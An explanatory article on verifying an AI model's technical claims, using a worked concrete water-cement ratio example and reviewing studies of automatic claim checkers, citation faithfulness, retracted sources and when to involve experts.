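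Experiments with AI advice partly support the argument. In *Fostering Appropriate Reliance on Large Language Models* (Kim, Vaughan and colleagues, 2025), 308 people answered factual questions with a model's help. Explanations made them rely more on the model's answers, both right and wrong. They relied less on wrong answers when the model gave sources or when its explanation contradicted itself. *Explanations Can Reduce Overreliance on AI Systems During Decision-Making* (Vasconcelos, Jörke and colleagues, 2023) reports five studies in which 731 people solved mazes with an AI's advice. Explanations reduced overreliance when they made checking the advice much easier than solving the maze unaided. Readers are therefore better served by a source they can open and a reason they can test than by a fluent paragraph.

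Neither study tested specialists, but in *Measuring the Impact of AI in the Diagnosis of Hospitalized Patients*, Jabbour, Fouhey and colleagues (2023) asked 457 hospital clinicians to diagnose patients with breathing failure. Without help, the clinicians were right 73.0% of the time. Advice from a deliberately biased model lowered this by 11.3 percentage points. Adding an explanation raised accuracy by 2.3 points, which was not statistically significant, even though some explanations showed the model relying on irrelevant parts of the X-ray. The explanations were highlighted images, and the clinicians might have found a written reason easier to dispute.

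## Checking a domain claim against sources and data

A written reason is easier to check if the reader splits it into separate claims. Suppose a model's report on the example concrete mix contains this invented sentence, which cites a real paper and makes four claims: "More water weakens the mix by 5 MPa per 0.05 of water-cement ratio because pores form, as shown in *Contribution to the Concrete Strength versus Water-Cement Ratio Relationship* (2008)."

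- Direction: more water lowers the strength.
- Size: each extra 0.05 of the ratio costs 5 MPa.
- Mechanism: the extra water leaves pores, and the pores weaken the concrete.
- Source: the 2008 paper shows this.

### Direction

An engineer checks the claimed direction of an effect by comparing it with the sign of the slope in a model fitted to measured mixes. The model has to include the variables that change along with water, or the sign can be wrong. The four mixes below are invented, but their strengths come from a design table in *Maximum Water-Cementitious Material Ratios and Minimum Design Strengths for Various Exposure Conditions*.

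| Cement (kg/m³) | Water (kg/m³) | Water-cement ratio | 28-day strength (MPa) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 250 | 152.5 | 0.61 | 25 |
| 250 | 172.5 | 0.69 | 20 |
| 450 | 189 | 0.42 | 40 |
| 450 | 211.5 | 0.47 | 35 |

In a regression on water alone, 10 more kilograms of water raise the predicted strength by 2.4 MPa, because the mixes with more water also have far more cement. When the regression also includes cement, the same 10 kilograms lower the predicted strength by 2.3 MPa. The claim about direction is therefore correct for the example mix if its cement stays at 350 kilograms.

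Whether more cement makes concrete stronger also depends on what the engineer holds fixed. More cement strengthens a mix if the water stays the same. But Popovics (1990), in *Analysis of Concrete Strength Versus Water-Cement Ratio Relationship*, found that of two comparable concretes with the same water-cement ratio, the one with more cement is weaker. A mix with 400 kilograms of cement and 200 of water should therefore be slightly weaker than one with 350 and 175.

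### Size

Before comparing values, an engineer should check the units and definitions. American tables give strength in pounds per square inch (psi), and 1,000 psi is about 6.9 MPa. "Water-cement ratio" may mean the ratio of water to all binders rather than to cement alone.

The next check is the range over which the figure holds. The design table gives these losses for concrete without entrained air, the tiny bubbles that producers add to protect against frost.

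| Water-cement ratio | 28-day strength (MPa) | Loss per 0.05 of the ratio (MPa) |
|---|---|---|
| 0.38 to 0.42 | 45 to 40 | 6.3 |
| 0.42 to 0.47 | 40 to 35 | 5.0 |
| 0.47 to 0.54 | 35 to 30 | 3.6 |
| 0.54 to 0.61 | 30 to 25 | 3.6 |
| 0.61 to 0.69 | 25 to 20 | 3.1 |
| 0.69 to 0.79 | 20 to 15 | 2.5 |

The 5 MPa figure is correct between ratios of 0.42 and 0.47 but twice the true value between 0.69 and 0.79. For the example mix, with a ratio of 0.50, the loss is about 3.6 MPa. The table implies a strength of about 33 MPa at 0.50, so extending the model's rule to 0.82 would leave about 1 MPa. The Pennsylvania Aggregates and Concrete Association (PACA) lists 2,000 psi (13.8 MPa) at that ratio.

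PACA's table shows the same flattening, from 4.9 MPa per 0.05 between 0.41 and 0.48 to 2.5 MPa per 0.05 between 0.68 and 0.82. This adds little independent support because both tables are probably based on the same institute's work. Pavement Interactive, a reference site for road engineers, describes the institute's values as general estimates that tend to be conservative, so a real mix may well be stronger than 33 MPa.

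A laboratory with its own results can check the claim better by fitting the slope and its confidence interval. Suppose its mixes, all with ratios between 0.45 and 0.60, lose 3.5 MPa per 0.05 increase in the ratio, with a standard error of 0.3. The 95% interval runs from 2.9 to 4.1 MPa, which excludes 5. With a standard error of 1.5, the interval would run from 0.6 to 6.4, and the data would be consistent with both 5 and 3.6. The American Concrete Institute (ACI) advises builders without past records to establish the relationship by testing the job's materials, including each type of cement they are likely to use.

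### Mechanism

Checking a claim about mechanism requires a source that describes the mechanism or an experiment that changes one step of it, because accurate predictions can't show whether the claim is true.

The 2008 paper lists three assumptions behind the usual strength formulas: the strength of the cement paste controls the strength of the concrete, the paste's strength depends strongly on its porosity, and the water-cement ratio determines the porosity. The paper is therefore good evidence that specialists accept this explanation, but weaker evidence that anyone has tested each assumption.

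Entrained air allows a partial test because it adds pores without changing the water-cement ratio. At a ratio of 0.50, the design table implies a strength of about 33 MPa without entrained air and 26 MPa with it. This supports the claim that pores weaken concrete, but it does not show that excess water leaves pores. A laboratory could test that by measuring the pore volume of samples cast with different amounts of water.

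### Source

*When fluency outpaces provenance*, an article on health misinformation, separates three questions about a citation: whether the source exists, whether it supports the specific claim, and whether it suits the reader's situation. Showing a reference usually answers only the first, and not always reliably.

Invented references get into the literature. Eye on Optics' *Fake citations abound in medical literature* (2026) reports that an audit in The Lancet found 4,046 fake citations in 2,810 biomedical papers. The rate had risen more than twelvefold since 2023, but fake citations still made up only about one in 24,000 of the references checked.

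A program that looks up references can also reject a genuine one if it requires the year to match. The 2008 paper dates Duff Abrams's classic bulletin *Design of Concrete Mixtures* to 1918, but the printing held in one digital library is dated May 1919.

The 2008 paper exists and supports the claim about pores, but it does not support a fixed loss of 5 MPa. According to its abstract, the change in strength depends on whether the engineer changes the ratio by adjusting the water or the cement, and formulas based on the ratio alone hold only within restricted limits. A corrected sentence would be: "With the cement unchanged, raising the water-cement ratio from 0.50 to 0.55 lowers the 28-day strength of ordinary concrete without entrained air by about 3.6 MPa." The design table is the source for the number, and the 2008 paper is a source for the claim about pores if the report needs it.

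### Automatic checkers

Checking every sentence this way takes too long for a large set of reports, so developers automate it in three steps.

1. A language model splits the text into atomic claims, the smallest statements that someone could check separately.
2. A search finds passages for each claim, or the program takes the passage that the text cites.
3. A checker decides whether the passage supports the claim.

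The checker may be an entailment model, a network trained to decide whether one text follows from another, or a general language model acting as a judge. *When Rubrics Fail* (2026), a paper on medical AI, instructs its judge not to fill gaps with its own medical knowledge. If the evidence doesn't address the claim, the judge must answer "not supported", even if it would otherwise rate the claim true. The evidence must also cover any numbers, units and qualifiers in the claim. Under these rules, a passage stating only that water weakens concrete would not support "by 5 MPa per 0.05".

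In *The Wisdom of the Loudest*, Goyal, Wang and Chandrasekharan (2026) used two models to check 2,000 atomic claims from Reddit Answers, a search feature that summarises users' comments. They tested each claim against the comments quoted in the answer, the comments listed as sources but not quoted, and the eight most similar comments that the system had retrieved but not shown. MiniCheck, a model built for checking facts against documents, found no support in any of these comments for 28.8% of the claims. GPT-4o-mini, used as a judge, found none for 11.0%. Both models rejected 8.7% of the claims, and at least one rejected 31.1%.

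Raw agreement looks high when most claims pass, so researchers often report Cohen's kappa:

kappa = (observed agreement − chance agreement) / (1 − chance agreement).

Kappa is 1 for perfect agreement and 0 for the agreement expected by chance. The two checkers gave the same overall verdict on 77.6% of claims, but two unrelated checkers with the same rejection rates would agree on 66.5%. Kappa is therefore 0.111 / 0.335, or about 0.33. It was 0.42 (moderate agreement) for the quoted comments and 0.09 for the comments the system retrieved but did not show. Support for a claim may be spread over several of those comments, which makes the judgment harder. Goyal and colleagues conclude that the true share of unsupported claims can't be determined from these results.

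In *Evaluating and Guarding Citation Faithfulness in Agentic Scientific Synthesis*, Goo, Kim and colleagues (2026) found the same problem in answers based on scientific papers. They ran five checkers on the same answers, and the share of citations classified as unsupported ranged from about 3% to 18%, depending on the checker. They also ran the checkers on 208 claims that people had already labelled.

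| Checker | Supported claims accepted | Unsupported claims flagged |
|---|---|---|
| AttrScore-3B, a small model trained to check citations | 90% | 54% |
| GPT-4o as judge | 46% | 92% |
| DeBERTa-NLI, an entailment model | 25% | 97% |

The strict checkers reported more unsupported citations largely because they rejected valid ones. A figure for unsupported claims therefore means little unless the study names its checker and shows how it performed on labelled cases.

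### What happens to flagged claims

In *Mitigating Hallucinations in Medical Question Answering on ESC Cardiology Guidelines*, Masimov, Baghirli and Rashid (2026) had GPT-5.4 answer 160 questions about heart disease from memory. GPT-4.1-mini then compared each claim in the answers with passages from four European guidelines, using four search set-ups and three runs of each. It flagged 606 claims as contradicting the guidelines, and the researchers examined each of these by hand.

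| Result of the human audit | Flagged claims |
|---|---|
| The claim contradicted the guideline | 284 |
| The claim agreed with the guideline, and the checker was wrong | 235 |
| The claim was correct according to another source | 50 |
| The claim followed a different version of the guideline | 37 |

Fewer than half of the flagged claims were real errors. When the team ran GPT-5.4 as a second judge, it repeated 113 of the first judge's 235 mistakes. It upheld 383 flags, of which 234 (61%) were real errors, so requiring both models to agree helped somewhat but missed 50 real errors. GPT-5.4 was not an ideal judge because it had also written the answers.

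Most of the real errors were near misses, such as a shifted threshold or a recommendation stated too strongly. A reader is unlikely to notice them, as with the claim of 5 MPa where the table gives 3.6. A single run of the checker caught only 36 to 41% of the distinct errors confirmed by the audit, and three runs together caught 71 to 80%. These figures leave out errors that no run flagged, so the real catch rates are probably lower.

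The system then rewrote the flagged claims, and this rewriting introduced 17 of the 49 real errors among the claims still flagged in the final answers. Masimov and colleagues report a roughly tenfold reduction in errors overall, but they compare 284 wrong claims with 32 wrong answers. The number of wrong claims fell from 284 to 49, or about sixfold.

Goo and colleagues mark doubtful citations for review instead of rewriting the claims. Their checker gives each citation a support score, and the system flags every score at or below a threshold. To set the threshold, they sort the scores of citations that people have labelled unsupported and take the one at position

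k = (n + 1) × target catch rate, rounded up.

With 99 labelled citations and a target of 90%, k is 90, so the threshold is the 90th lowest score. The rule then catches at least 90% of new unsupported citations on average, provided they resemble the labelled ones. When the new citations were harder to judge than the labelled ones, it caught only 37%. An engineer would therefore need to set the threshold using mistaken claims about concrete rather than obviously irrelevant passages.

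### Large tests of citations

In *An Automated Framework for Assessing How Well LLMs Cite Relevant Medical References*, Wu, Wu and colleagues (2025) tested seven models with SourceCheckup, a program that writes medical questions, splits a model's answers into statements and compares each statement with its cited sources. The test covered 800 questions and 58,000 pairs of statements and sources. Between 50% and 90% of the answers were not fully supported by their sources. For GPT-4o with web search, about 30% of the individual statements lacked support.

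This checker seems fairly good. *How well do LLMs cite relevant medical references?* (2024), an earlier version of the study, reports that the checker's verdicts matched the consensus of three doctors 88% of the time. The doctors agreed with one another less often than that, according to Stanford HAI's *Generating Medical Errors*.

Newer models still cite pages that don't support their claims. In *Cited but Not Verified*, Onweller, Lumer and colleagues (2026) had 14 models search the web and write reports with citations. For the 11 models from OpenAI, Anthropic and Google, at least 94% of the links worked and more than 80% led to a page on the right subject. But the cited page supported the facts in only 39 to 77% of cases, with Claude Opus 4.5 doing best.

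Raising the limit on searches and other tool calls from 2 to 150 lowered the share of supported claims from 79% to 17% for GPT-5.4 and from 80% to 58% for Claude Opus 4.6. The quality of the links and subjects stayed about the same.

These rates may make the citations look worse than they are. The program applied a citation at the end of a passage to all the uncited sentences before it, though the model may not have meant it to cover them all. It also counted uncertain cases as failures. Still, these choices don't easily explain the large gap between how often the cited pages were relevant and how often they supported the claims.

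### Retracted and outdated sources

A claim can be fully supported by its source and still be false because the source is wrong. For example, the text of a paper on a new binder still supports every claim taken from it after a journal has withdrawn the paper. Goo and colleagues found that their checker's verdicts had almost no relation to whether a medical study's answer was yes or no (kappa 0.02), which confirmed that the checker does not measure correctness.

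Asking a language model whether a paper has been retracted is unreliable. Thelwall (2026), in *Do Large Language Models know Which Published Articles have been Retracted?*, gave three open models the titles and abstracts of 161 well-known retracted articles. In 82 to 88% of cases, the models answered that the article had not been retracted. Even when they answered correctly, their reasons were often wrong. They made the opposite mistake only 28 times on 34,070 sound articles. Thelwall concludes that models can hardly tell retracted studies from valid ones unless they check online.

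The knowledge base should therefore store each paper's status as a field, which a program regularly updates from a list of retractions. Design codes also need a version field, since 37 of the flagged heart-disease claims followed a different edition of the guideline. Papers that other researchers dispute are harder to handle, because a program can't settle the dispute by checking a list. A system can at least retrieve the criticism along with the paper and leave the decision to an expert.

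### Which claims need an expert

Automatic checks cost little. Masimov and colleagues paid $51.82 for all the model calls in their study, not counting the expert's time. In *Using Large Language Models to Address Contextual Questions in Systematic Reviews*, people spent 10 to 60 minutes per review evaluating and fact-checking a model's answers. An engineer should therefore first ask whether anyone would act differently if a claim were missing from the report. For the example mix, an engineer could handle the claims as follows.

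| Claim in the report | Treatment |
|---|---|
| Hydration makes concrete stronger over time | Delete it, because the forecast and the decision stay the same |
| More water lowers the strength | Let a program compare it with the fitted sign |
| The ratio costs 3.6 MPa per 0.05 | Let a program compare it with the laboratory's interval |
| The mix contains ordinary cement | Keep it for the engineer to confirm |
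| The same rule holds for this local slag | Ask an expert, or cast and crush samples |
| A paper supports the safety margin | Have an expert read the paper |

For a forecast within the range of the tested mixes, the model's past errors are better evidence of accuracy than an explanation, so the explanation can be left out. Outside that range, the forecast may depend on the mechanism the explanation describes, so it is worth having an expert check that mechanism.

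Disagreement between checkers can also help experts choose which claims to review. Without seeing any model's verdict, a doctor reviewed 100 claims that Masimov and colleagues' checker had accepted. Three of the 11 claims that GPT-5.4 disputed were wrong, compared with 2 of the other 89. The numbers are small, but they suggest that experts would find more errors in the same time by reviewing disputed claims than a random sample.

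One checker's flag is not enough reason to delete an important claim, since more than half of the flags in that study were not real errors. Reviewers can also save time by checking each repeated claim only once. The 606 flagged claims included only 160 distinct ones, and reports on 200 similar concrete mixes would probably repeat the same few statements about water.
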